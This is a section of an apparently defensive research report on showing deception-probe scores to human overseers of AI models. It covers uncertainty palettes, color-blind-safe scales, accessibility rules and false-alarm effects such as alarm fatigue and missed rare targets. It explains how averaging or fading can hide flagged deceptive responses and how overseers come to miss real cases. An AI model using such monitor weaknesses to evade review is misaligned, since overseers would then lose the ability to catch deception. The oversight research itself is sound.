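*Evaluating the Influence of Surprise and Suppression Techniques in Map Visualizations* (Ndlovu, 2023) tested the palette on US county maps of vaccination and poverty. Counties with few people often have extreme rates by chance, and a plain map makes them look as important as counties with many. Dewey County, with 5,892 people and a vaccination rate of 82%, gets the same dark green as Coconino County, with 143,476 people and a rate of 80%.

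The 300 participants saw a plain map of rates, a map of "surprise", or a value-suppressing map of both. Surprise is a statistic that gives less weight to unusual values that chance could explain. People with the value-suppressing map did at least as well as those with the plain map at picking counties with high or low rates. The surprise map led people to pick counties with large populations.

The comments were less encouraging, and suggest that many participants considered only some of the measures on their map. *Taken By Surprise?* (2023), the paper version of the study, describes the tasks as map exploration, which lets people ignore what they don't understand. An overseer in a hurry might likewise read the hue as the score and ignore how faded it is.

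*Colour Blinded by the Noise*, a thesis chapter from Monash University, tests whether people can still see a pattern when the data behind it are uncertain. The test used plates like those for color blindness, each with about 1,000 colored circles, roughly a fifth of which formed a digit. Each circle represented an estimate with some uncertainty. The researchers varied the average difference between the digit and its background, the uncertainty of the estimates, and the type of coloring, which gave 125 plates. The 137 participants named the digit or said they saw none.

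In this test, a good display lets the digit fade as the uncertainty grows, at about the rate at which a statistical test would stop detecting the difference. The five types of coloring gave these results:

| Coloring | Effect of greater uncertainty on seeing the digit |
|---|---|
| Plain color for the average | none |
| Bivariate, less saturated when uncertain | none |
| Value-suppressing | little clear effect until the highest level, where the digit vanished |
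| Pixel: each circle divided into 50 random draws from its distribution | steady fading |
| Blended: the same 50 draws mixed into one color | steady fading |

People saw the digit in the bivariate coloring as often as if the display had left out the uncertainty. The value-suppressing palette hid uncertain digits, but at the highest level of uncertainty it hid all of them, including some that a statistical test would have detected. The pixel and blended versions matched the statistical tests most closely, although they hid too much when uncertainty was low and too little when it was high.

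People managed this while rarely spending more than a few seconds on a plate, according to *Supplementary Material for “Colour Blinded by the Noise”*.

All the circles in each of these plates had the same uncertainty, but the words and responses in a probe display will vary in theirs. The researchers also knew the full range of the data when they set up the bivariate and value-suppressing palettes, and a developer monitoring live traffic won't. In the blended version, the mixed colors also may not appear anywhere in the legend.

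### Should a display hide uncertain scores?

In the Monash test, a display fails if people can see an uncertain pattern. This is reasonable for a researcher looking for interesting patterns in a heatmap, because hiding noise prevents false discoveries. It's a poor standard for triage, where missing a deception may be far worse than making an unnecessary check. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, an overseer should open any response with more than about a 1% chance of being deceptive. A response with a high but uncertain score may have a chance well above that.

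If the scores from differently trained probes follow a normal distribution, a developer can estimate the chance that another probe of the same kind would score a response above the threshold. The table compares this chance with the color from the value-suppressing palette, where a standard deviation of 2.5 counts as the maximum uncertainty.

| Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that another probe would flag it | Palette color |
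|---|---|---|---|
| +2.4 | 0.16 | almost 100% | seventh of eight |
| +2.4 | 2.0 | 76% | neutral |
| +0.9 | 0.16 | 27% | fifth of eight |
| −1.0 | 2.0 | 16% | neutral |
| −1.0 | 0.16 | almost 0% | fourth of eight |

The palette gives the same neutral color to a response that another probe would probably flag and one that it probably wouldn't. It also colors the response at +0.9 more strongly than the uncertain one at +2.4, although the uncertain one is almost three times as likely to be flagged.

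Uncertainty should affect an overseer's judgment differently depending on the score. It weakens the case against a response that scores +2.4, but it's a reason to look again at one that scores −1.0. A palette that fades every uncertain score can't show this difference.

Disagreement between probes may also be a sign of deception rather than noise. Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception need different probes, and recommended building probes for specific threats. If a probe for lies under pressure scores a response at +4 and probes for forgery and exaggeration score it near zero, the +4 may be correct. Averaging the scores would hide the high one, and a value-suppressing palette could then hide the average.

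The wildfire experiment shows that fading can affect decisions. Matzen and colleagues also drew maps in which greater transparency meant lower risk. They paid a bonus that made leaving the better choice whenever the risk was at least 40%. In the maps with the narrowest bands, people at a risk of 40 to 60% left significantly less often with transparency than with any other coloring. In a second experiment, with 72 people, rates of leaving were low with both orange and blue. In a third, with 80 people, adding black borders around the bands helped a little, but not significantly.

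Transparency in those maps represented the risk itself rather than uncertainty about it, so this is indirect evidence about fading uncertain scores. Matzen and colleagues also note that an earlier wildfire study found somewhat more evacuation with transparent maps than with maps that used hue. Still, a faint mark may make a danger seem smaller even when the legend gives the correct number. The same concern applies to ordinary text heatmaps, many of which vary the opacity of a single tint.

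One solution is to combine the score and its uncertainty into a single value, the chance that a similar probe would flag the response, which an ordinary sequential scale can show. In the example, the uncertain response at +2.4 would get 76% of full color and the uncertain one at −1.0 would get 16%. The label has to make clear that 76% is the chance of a flag from a similar probe, not the chance that the response is deceptive. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough assumption with only five probes, especially when they split into two groups as they do for response B.

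### Separate marks for uncertainty

A list of responses has room to show the score and its uncertainty separately. A small plot could have one dot for each probe and a line at the threshold. For response B, the overseer would see three dots well above the line and two below it. An error bar takes up less space, but it would hide this split and suggest that the most likely score is near the middle, where none of the five probe scores fall. Readers could also take the ends of the bar too literally, since Matzen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people treat things inside a visual boundary as different in kind from things outside it.

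It would be even simpler to show an ordinary colored score beside a second column with a short phrase such as "3 of 5 probes", which needs no legend. But what the count means depends on which probes are used, since three probes from the same cluster provide little more evidence than one. The column should also name the probe with the highest score, so that the overseer knows what to look for in the transcript.

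Overseers may ignore a second column, as some of Ndlovu's participants ignored part of their map. For triage, it's safer to have the review rule account for disagreement between the probes. The system could flag a response if any of the specialized probes scores above its own threshold. This would catch kinds of deception that only one probe detects, but the developer would have to raise the thresholds to keep false alarms from increasing.

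Textures are another option. Acosta-Hernández and colleagues cite an experiment by Retchless and Brewer on eight designs for bivariate maps, in which people most often preferred a pattern drawn over the colors. That preference doesn't show that people read the pattern more accurately, and a pattern behind a word would make the word harder to read. Hatching could work in a margin strip beside a passage, where it wouldn't cover any text.

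Highlighted text has little room for a second value. The growing square that did well in the grid of fares would cover the letters. The pixel idea would divide the highlight behind a short word into five vertical strips, one for each probe. If the highlight were 36 pixels wide, each strip would be about 7 pixels wide, and people are poor at comparing colors in marks that small. A dotted underline could mark words the probes disagree about, with the separate scores shown on hover, so that the background color would still show only the score.

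Unfamiliar text needs a different kind of warning because every score in the response may be unreliable. A line at the top, such as "unlike the training data", would warn the overseer directly. Fading all the words would make the transcript look harmless without evidence that it is.

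## What do color-blind overseers need?

An overseer with color-vision deficiency needs a color scale whose order is clear even if they can't tell some of the hues apart, and a flag they can recognize without seeing its color. The evidence comes from models of color vision, accessibility rules for websites, and one experiment on AI heatmaps drawn over images. Nobody seems to have tested a probe display with color-blind people.

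### Three types of cone

People see color with three types of light-sensitive cells called cones. L cones respond most to yellow and orange light, M cones to yellow-green light, and S cones to blue and violet light. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Color vision deficiency*, genetic changes can remove the L or M cones or alter their pigment. Either change makes some reds, yellows and greens hard to tell apart.

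| Cone | Name if altered | Name if missing | Colors people confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | protanomaly | protanopia | reds, yellows and greens, with reds looking dark |
| M | deuteranomaly | deuteranopia | reds, yellows and greens |
| S | tritanomaly | tritanopia | blue and green, dark blue and black |

Most people with a color vision deficiency still have all three types of cone cell, but two of the types respond to nearly the same wavelengths. Deuteranomaly is by far the most common form.

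*Worldwide prevalence of red-green color deficiency* (2012), a review of population surveys, reports that the deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.4% of women of European descent, and 4 to 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men. A meta-analysis, *Prevalence of color vision deficiency in Africa*, found color vision deficiency in 2.1% of males and 0.3% of females. Inherited problems with S cones affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 people.

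At the European rates, a team of ten men has about a 57% chance of including someone with red-green deficiency, and a team of five men and five women has about a 35% chance. Some people also lose color vision later, from eye disease or drugs such as chloroquine, so testing new staff wouldn't identify everyone.

### What happens to the colors

Software can estimate how a display looks to someone with a deficiency. The model by Machado, Oliveira and Fernandes (2009), in *A Physiologically-based Model for Simulation of Color Vision Deficiency*, multiplies a color's red, green and blue values (*R*, *G* and *B*) by a table of nine numbers. For someone with no M cones, the equations are:

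new red = 0.367*R* + 0.861*G* − 0.228*B*

new green = 0.280*R* + 0.673*G* + 0.047*B*

new blue = −0.012*R* + 0.043*G* + 0.969*B*

Here we treat the values as amounts of light from 0 to 1, and change any result outside that range to the nearest limit. Pure red (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.28, 0), a brownish yellow. A medium green (0, 0.42, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.28, 0.02), which is almost the same color.

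The next table applies the model to colors that a probe display might use. The numbers are color differences (ΔE). The jet and gray scales cover raw scores from −4 to +4, as before.

| Colors compared | Normal vision | No M cones | No L cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium green and red | 145 | 8 | 31 |
| Pure blue and red | 176 | 173 | 143 |
| White and red | 115 | 76 | 76 |
| Jet at +0.5 and +1.5 | 57 | 12 | 20 |
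| Gray scale at +0.5 and +1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

These estimates are rough because the ΔE formula is based on people with normal vision, but they suggest that a green-to-red scale could fail completely. A difference of 8, almost all of it between blue and yellow, is about the smallest that people with normal vision would notice between two highlighted short words. With a half-strength deficiency of the M cones, the difference would be about 46. Many people with the partial form could therefore tell the two colors apart, but less easily.

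Red and blue remain easy to distinguish, which helps displays like Bajwa and Poesio's. However, the red end may look brownish yellow, so a legend with only the words "red means deceptive" would be confusing. The legend should show a sample of each color beside its meaning. The purple suggested earlier for ordinary heatmaps turns dark blue in the simulation, so it stays distinct from alarm red but not from any blue on the same page.

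Jet loses about four fifths of the difference between a harmless word at +0.5 and a flagged one at +1.5. The remaining difference is larger than on the gray scale, but both words now look yellow. *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency* (Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow, 2018) shows that jet turns into a scale with dark yellow at the top and a broad, bright band in the middle, where values are hard to tell apart. This makes jet's false peak at yellow more confusing.

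Grays, which have equal amounts of red, green and blue, don't change because the multipliers in each of the three equations add up to 1. Colored scales change, but a large, steady change in lightness usually keeps its direction. For example, lightness drops from white to red by 47 units for someone with normal vision, 40 for someone without M cones and 60 for someone without L cones.

A flag's hue matters more in dark mode. Pure red has a lightness of 53 with normal vision but only 40 without L cones, so a red flag on a black page would look dimmer to overseers who lack them. A lighter color such as yellow would be safer.

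### How cividis works

Cividis is a blue-to-yellow scale designed to look almost the same to people with and without red-green deficiency. Nuñez and colleagues made it from viridis as follows:

1. Simulate viridis as it would look to someone with no M cones, using Machado and colleagues' model.
2. Convert the simulated colors to CAM02-UCS, which describes each color by its lightness and two color coordinates.
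3. Trace the path of the two color coordinates and choose 256 equally spaced points along it.
4. Find the darkest and lightest version of each point that a screen can show, then fit the steepest straight line of lightness within those limits.
5. Convert the results back to screen colors.

A color scale designed for people without M cones also works for people with milder forms of that deficiency, because it doesn't rely on any hue that they might see poorly. It is also close to optimal for the other two types of color vision deficiency.

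Viridis was already nearly uniform in the simulation, with only a small flaw near the middle. It also uses more hues than cividis, so people with normal color vision can see finer differences with it. Nuñez and colleagues recommend keeping both available. They judged the scales with color formulas and did not test viewers.

Cividis works better for plots, such as small heatmaps that show several transcripts side by side, than for highlighted text. On a white page, a developer would reverse it so that darker colors meant higher scores, but all the harmless words would then be highlighted in yellow. A single hue that fades to white avoids this and still changes steadily in lightness.

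### An experiment with three color scales

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested whether the cividis color map makes AI heatmaps easier for people with impaired vision. They recruited 455 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw 16 images, each with an AI's classification and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. They judged whether the classification was correct, then rated their confidence, mental effort and how efficiently they could work.

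Each participant saw heatmaps from one of three standard explanation methods. The heatmaps used three color scales, and every participant saw all three: blue–white–red, cividis, and coolwarm (a softer blue-to-red scale).

Of the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, 55 chose "color blindness" and 23 chose "low vision" or "other". The researchers didn't test anyone's vision or report results for the color-blind participants alone. About 12% of the sample reported color blindness, well above the roughly 4% expected in a mixed-sex group, so some people may have misreported it.

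Accuracy didn't differ significantly between people with and without impairments on any scale. But average accuracy was only 51.4%, barely better than guessing, even though participants were 73% confident on average. They gave the positive answer in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, so their answers barely depended on whether it was right. A task this hard can't show whether a color scale helps people read a heatmap accurately.

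People with impairments gave worse ratings on every scale, reporting less confidence, more effort and less efficiency. The table gives the size of each gap as a rank-biserial correlation, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one.

| Scale | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue–white–red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
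| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| All scales combined | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If we pick one person from each group at random and ignore ties, a value of 0.30 means the person without an impairment gives the better rating about 65% of the time. A value of 0.69 means this happens about 85% of the time.

Labarta and colleagues conclude that cividis failed to close the gaps and sometimes widened them. The first claim is well supported for their participants, but the second is less certain. They tested each gap separately, but didn't test whether it was significantly larger with cividis than with blue–white–red. The p-values for cividis and coolwarm are also much too large for effects of this size in groups of 377 and 78, which suggests fewer people contributed to those results. If so, chance could explain much of the difference between the scales.

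The small gap with blue–white–red is plausible, since people with red-green deficiency can usually distinguish blue from red. Some explanation methods also give negative values to areas that count against an answer, and a white midpoint, which cividis lacks, makes the change of sign easy to see. The result might have been different for a probe score that runs in only one direction. For probe displays, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that an "accessible" scale is enough.

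### What the accessibility rules require

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The current version, 2.2, is also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025). Internal company tools may not have to follow it, but it is a sensible minimum.

Under Rule 1.4.1, color can't be the only visual means of conveying information. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* explains that a difference in lightness counts as a second cue if the two colors have a contrast ratio of at least 3. A typical amber and pure red have a ratio of 2.4, so an amber "review" flag and a red "block" flag would fail.

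If an overseer has to recognize a particular color, the display needs another indicator, however high the contrast ratio. W3C gives the example of an outline that is green for valid entries and red for invalid ones. A colored flag that appears alone also needs another indicator, because the overseer has no second flag to compare it with.

Rule 1.4.11 requires a contrast ratio of at least 3 between a meaningful graphic, such as a status icon without text, and the colors next to it. The same amber has a ratio of 1.7 against a white page, so an amber dot would fail unless it had a dark outline or a label with the same information. *Non-text Contrast*, a guide from the education publisher Pearson, notes that the rule exempts color gradients that represent a measurement, such as heatmaps. A separate flag on top of a heatmap probably isn't exempt.

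These ratios limit how many flat highlight colors a display can use. Black text on a white page has a ratio of 21, and text on a highlight must meet the 4.5 minimum. If a highlight has a ratio of 3 against the white page, black text on it has a ratio of 7. A second highlight, darker than the first by another factor of 3, would reduce the text's ratio to 2.3, which is below the minimum. An overseer who can pass, review or block a response therefore needs a cue besides lightness to tell "review" from "block".

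The contrast formula assumes normal vision. Black text on pure red has a ratio of 5.3, which passes, but the ratio falls to 3.3 in the simulation of vision without L cones. A paler red would give overseers without L cones more contrast.

A future version, WCAG 3, may change the contrast formula. Roselli (2026) reports in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026* that the working group hadn't chosen a replacement, and W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says the standard is still a few years from completion, so developers can safely design for version 2.2 for now.

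### One flag without color

Suppose a response scores +2.4, with flags for review at +1 and for blocking at +3. The display marks it with an amber dot. An overseer without M cones sees a yellow dot and has to remember whether a "block" dot would be darker. The developer could add any of these cues:

| Cue | What the display shows | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | one exclamation mark for review, two for block | which action to take |
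| Word and number | "Review: +2.4 (flag at +1.0)" | the action, the score and the distance from the threshold |
| Position | a black dot to the right of a threshold line | that the score is above the threshold, and roughly by how much |
| Underline | a dark line under the passage that caused the flag | where to start reading |

The word and number are the most useful addition to a list of responses because they give the exact meaning and need no legend. Position makes it easier to compare many responses at once. Inside a transcript, the underline marks the passage, which neither of these can do. The symbol adds little when the word is already there, but it helps where space is short.

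The underline needs a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 against the page and shouldn't be very thin. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.11 Non-text Contrast (Level AA)* warns that screens can draw thin lines much fainter than the color the developer chose. It also says people must be able to see that a graphic exists before they interact with it, so a score that appears only on hover can't replace a visible flag.

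W3C also suggests testing a gradient by assuming that the part with the least contrast is invisible, then checking whether the graphic still makes sense. In a text heatmap, this means ignoring the palest highlights and checking that an overseer could still find the flagged passage. Simulating color blindness at half and full strength would catch other problems, but it can't replace a trial with color-blind overseers.

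None of these visual cues helps someone who uses a screen reader, which speaks the text on a page aloud, but other WCAG rules cover screen readers. The software could read the word and number if they were real text rather than part of an image, but the developer would also have to add hidden labels to mark the start and end of the underlined passage.

### Printouts and poor screens

The same cues help when the display loses color. In a grayscale printout of a blue–white–red heatmap, pure blue has a lightness of 32 and pure red 53. The words with the lowest scores would look darkest, so a colleague could suspect the wrong ones. A scale from white to one dark color would still show the scores in order.

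Poor screens and projectors often wash out pale tints, which could hide a score just above the threshold. Many older people also don't see color well, according to W3C. Bold outlines and printed numbers should be easier to see than a faint highlight in both cases. Nuñez and colleagues warn that screens with a wider range of colors may make cividis obsolete, but developers could recalculate it by changing one setting in their software.

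## How do display errors turn into false alarms?

When deception is rare, most flags are false even if the probe is good. A display that makes overseers act on slightly lower scores can therefore add thousands of false alarms while catching almost no more deception. Nobody seems to have measured this with probe scores. The evidence on how people respond to false alarms comes from hospitals, simulated control rooms, visual searches and face matching.

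Suppose, for illustration, that a company's models write 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe flags 1% of the innocent responses and 95% of the deceptive ones, roughly the rates Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues achieved in their tests. If the display has an amber band that starts a little below the threshold, and overseers treat amber as a flag, they act on 3% of the innocent responses and 98% of the deceptive ones.

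| | Acting at the threshold | Acting on amber |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 999 | 2,997 |
| Deceptive responses flagged | 95 | 98 |
| Deceptive responses missed | 5 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 3.2% |

The probe's scores are the same in both columns, but the amber band adds 1,998 false alarms and three true alarms, or 666 false alarms for each additional true one. At ten minutes per review, that is about 333 hours of work.

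### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might raise too many false alarms. They may be unable to tell innocent cases from guilty ones, or they may be too quick to call a case guilty. The theory measures the first with sensitivity, *d*′, and the second with the criterion, *c*. Both come from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

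*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.64 and *z*(1%) is −2.33. A person with a *d*′ of 0 is doing no better than guessing. A positive *c* means that the person is reluctant to raise a flag, and a negative *c* means that they raise flags readily.

Overseers who act at the threshold have a sensitivity (*d*′) of 3.97 and a criterion (*c*) of 0.34. Those who act on amber have nearly the same sensitivity, 3.93, but a lower criterion, −0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the score at which they act is less than half a standard deviation lower.

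A display that makes scores hard to read precisely lowers overseers' sensitivity, and changing their criterion can't restore the original results. Suppose overseers use the right criterion but misread each score by a random amount, with the same standard deviation as the scores. Their sensitivity falls from 3.97 to 3.97/√2, or 2.81. They could then flag 95 of the deceptive responses only by accepting about 12,200 false alarms, up from 999. If they kept false alarms at 999, they would flag 69 deceptive responses.

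### Which display errors blur and which shift

The table sorts errors from earlier sections by their main effect.

| Display error | Effect | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling within each response | blurs | a fully red word in every response |
| Flat stretch of color at the threshold | blurs | one color for harmless and flagged scores |
| Lightness that rises and then falls | blurs | dark marks for very low and very high scores |
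| Highlights that look stronger on long words | blurs | unequal marks for equal scores |
| Midpoint at the innocent average | shifts | red on half of all innocent tokens |
| Sharp color change below the threshold | shifts | an apparent threshold in the wrong place |
| Color range that ends below the threshold | both | full color on harmless and suspicious scores alike |

Rescaling within the response is the worst of these errors for triage. It makes the highest-scoring word equally red in every response, so an overseer who goes by the reddest word has to open all 100,000 responses or none. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and *d*′ is zero.

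Small shifts are easy to produce by accident. Crameri and colleagues found that the jet color map distorts data by up to 7% of the data range. On a scale spanning eight standard deviations, that is up to 0.56 standard deviations, slightly more than the shift in the illustration. A shift can also cause misses, for example when a longer color range makes scores at the threshold appear green.

If a display makes every score look redder than it should, an overseer who knows this can compensate by waiting for a darker color before flagging anything. But overseers only learn to compensate if they find out which flags were right, and with deception that may take weeks or never happen. If the display makes different scores look the same, overseers can't compensate at all, because the information they need to tell the scores apart isn't on the screen.

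### Crying wolf

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (holding back when it is silent). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how to measure both with signal detection theory. People who take an alarm seriously need less evidence of their own to act after an alarm than after silence. The larger this difference, the more weight they give the system.

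Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews four experiments by Manzey and colleagues from 2014 in which people ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The share of alarms that were correct varied from 10% to 90%. When people couldn't check the alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. Ignoring nearly all of them was common only when half or fewer were correct.

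When people could check the alarms against further information, they ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when the second task became more demanding. An overseer can always check a flag by reading the transcript, so the cry-wolf effect may be mild when the queue is short and much worse when it is long.

Schuler also pooled data from 22 publications in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point drop in the share of alarms that were right, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points less often and checked them about 5 points more often. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but together they suggest that people ignored a small part of the alarms they would otherwise have followed. People switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms were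 right. A deception probe will probably stay far below 70%, so most overseers should want to check its flags. The 3.2% in the illustration is lower than any share Manzey and colleagues tested.

False alarms may also make people trust an aid less when it is silent. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues that Schuler describes, an aid that was 60% reliable and whose only errors were false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People with this aid did worse at their tracking task than people with no aid.

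Other results suggest that misses can matter more than false alarms. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that people followed alarms without checking about a quarter less often when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on the absence of an alarm fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%, so they were more sensitive to misses. Wickens and Colcombe found in 2007 that student pilots using a 75% reliable aid did better when its errors were mostly false alarms than when false alarms and misses were equally common.

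The aids in these experiments missed many real events, and participants learned of the misses. Overseers of a deception probe see every false alarm they review but may never hear about a miss, so they are more likely to learn that the probe flags too much than that it flags too little.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* defines alarm fatigue as a lack of response caused by too many alarms, and cites estimates that 80 to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

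In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable. On the general ward, 39% of these alarms correctly reported the patient's condition, but only 1.0% were actionable. A deception probe could have the same problem if it correctly flagged hundreds of harmless lies.

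The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no staff were in the room.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The two higher groups differed significantly from the lowest, but not from each other. On the ward, the slowdown came from the longest waits. The median response time was shorter in the noisiest group (8.3 minutes) than in the quietest (9.8 minutes), but a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest.

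This is good evidence that nurses respond more slowly to patients whose monitors sound constantly, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse may also know that one child sets off the monitor by kicking, in which case a slow response is sensible.

A larger 2017 study led by Bonafide recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. Their responses also slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift. The researchers suspected that long-term exposure to useless alarms mattered more than recent exposure. If so, an afternoon without false flags wouldn't undo the effect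 of months of them on overseers. The fast response to lethal rhythms is more encouraging because it suggests that people keep responding quickly to one kind of alarm after they have slowed down for the rest.

Many useless alarms are very short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study from March 2026, reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A probe that flags a response for one high-scoring token has a similar fault, because it raises an alarm over a brief spike.

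### When is an unreliable aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results in 2007 to compare people who used a diagnostic aid with people who did the same task alone. They put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with the aid than without it.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe point out that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

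In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously for the FAA, using 12 studies. They estimated a break-even point of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, so the popular figure of 70% is at best a rough guide.

Reliability is also the wrong measure for a deception probe, because it counts every honest response the probe leaves unflagged as a success. The probe in the illustration is right about 98,996 of the 100,000 responses, so it is 99% reliable even though more than nine in ten of its flags are false. A probe that never flagged anything would do better by this measure, at 99.9%.

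Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the tool they assessed, which predicts when two aircraft will fly too close together. The tool passed the 65% mark when they counted every time it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none of them. They looked instead for a minimum share of alerts that must be correct, but found no reliable link between the share of correct alerts and how much an aid helped. So nobody can say that a probe becomes useful once, for example, 10% of its flags are right.

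### Missing what is rare

False alarms also make real cases harder to find, because people who search for something rare often miss it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described this low-prevalence effect in 2005. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of searches or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

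People miss the rarest targets most often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the illustration, deception occurs in 0.1% of all responses but in 8.7% of flagged ones. A good probe therefore both selects what overseers read and makes deception common enough there that they expect to find it. The amber band lowers the share of deceptive responses among flagged ones to 3.2%. Reading a transcript differs from scanning an X-ray for a knife, though, and overseers who know which passage caused the flag may miss fewer real cases.

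Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people usually have fewer hits and fewer false alarms when targets are rare. This suggests that they need more evidence before they report a target (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms) and stop searching sooner. Cox compares this with an opposite effect, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as it becomes rarer. After a long run of pale responses, an overseer might start to treat light pink as suspicious. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger with probe scores.

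Misses of this kind are hard to prevent. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It mixed in short bursts of searches in which targets were common, then told people whether they had been right. A company could copy this by slipping known deceptive responses into the queue and telling overseers afterwards how they did. The planted cases should cover several kinds of deception, since practice at spotting fake invoices may not help anyone spot a concealed goal.

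### False alarms that look real

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but the remaining ones may be harder to recognize. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) measured this with pairs of photos that four commercial systems would wrongly accept as the same person. The study sorted the pairs by the strictest threshold at which a system would still accept them. The thresholds ranged from accepting one in 1,000 pairs of different people to accepting one in a million.

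The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They didn't know what the system had decided.

| Strictness needed to reject the pair | Reviewers' *d*′ | Reviewers' *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 1.81 | 0.46 |
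| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lower group and 21% in the higher group. They also rejected a third of the true matches, perhaps because most of the pairs they saw were of different people.

The falling *c* that Edakoth and colleagues interpret as a weaker bias toward answering "different" has a simpler explanation. Reviewers saw the pairs in random order and couldn't know which group a pair belonged to, so they couldn't apply a different standard to each group. The formula measures *c* from the midpoint between the two kinds of pair. If false matches look more like true ones, that midpoint moves and *c* falls, even though the reviewer's standard stays the same. Anyone who uses these formulas to compare two probe displays should watch for this shift.

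Strict settings prevent far more errors than they cause, although the researchers warn that such settings increase the risk in uses such as policing. Going from one false match in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes 99% of false matches. Even if reviewers then accept 21% of those that remain instead of 8.5%, the number that gets past both the system and the reviewer falls about fortyfold.

The four systems were about equally accurate on their own, but reviewers accepted nearly twice as many of the hardest false matches from some systems as from others. Two deception probes with the same AUROC could differ in the same way. If one probe mistakes cooking recipes for lies, overseers will waste time but won't be misled, whereas if the other flags honest confessions, a tired overseer might well confirm the false alarms. A developer choosing between them should have people review the false flags of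 each.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels, which show how likely it is to be right. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task with a joystick while they monitored four numbers for signs of a signal, with help from an automatic alarm. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. But the evidence is thin. Schuler notes that the study had only six participants, who each did roughly 8,000 trials, and that a four-level alarm beat an on-off alarm only when the tracking was difficult.

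In a later test by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), people used a graded visual alarm to pick out possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar. The alarm didn't improve their sensitivity, but it changed their criterion and where they looked. This is roughly what we should expect, since a grade helps people judge how much to trust the alarm, not how to read the radar.

The next table divides the illustration's flags into three levels. It assumes that innocent and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width.

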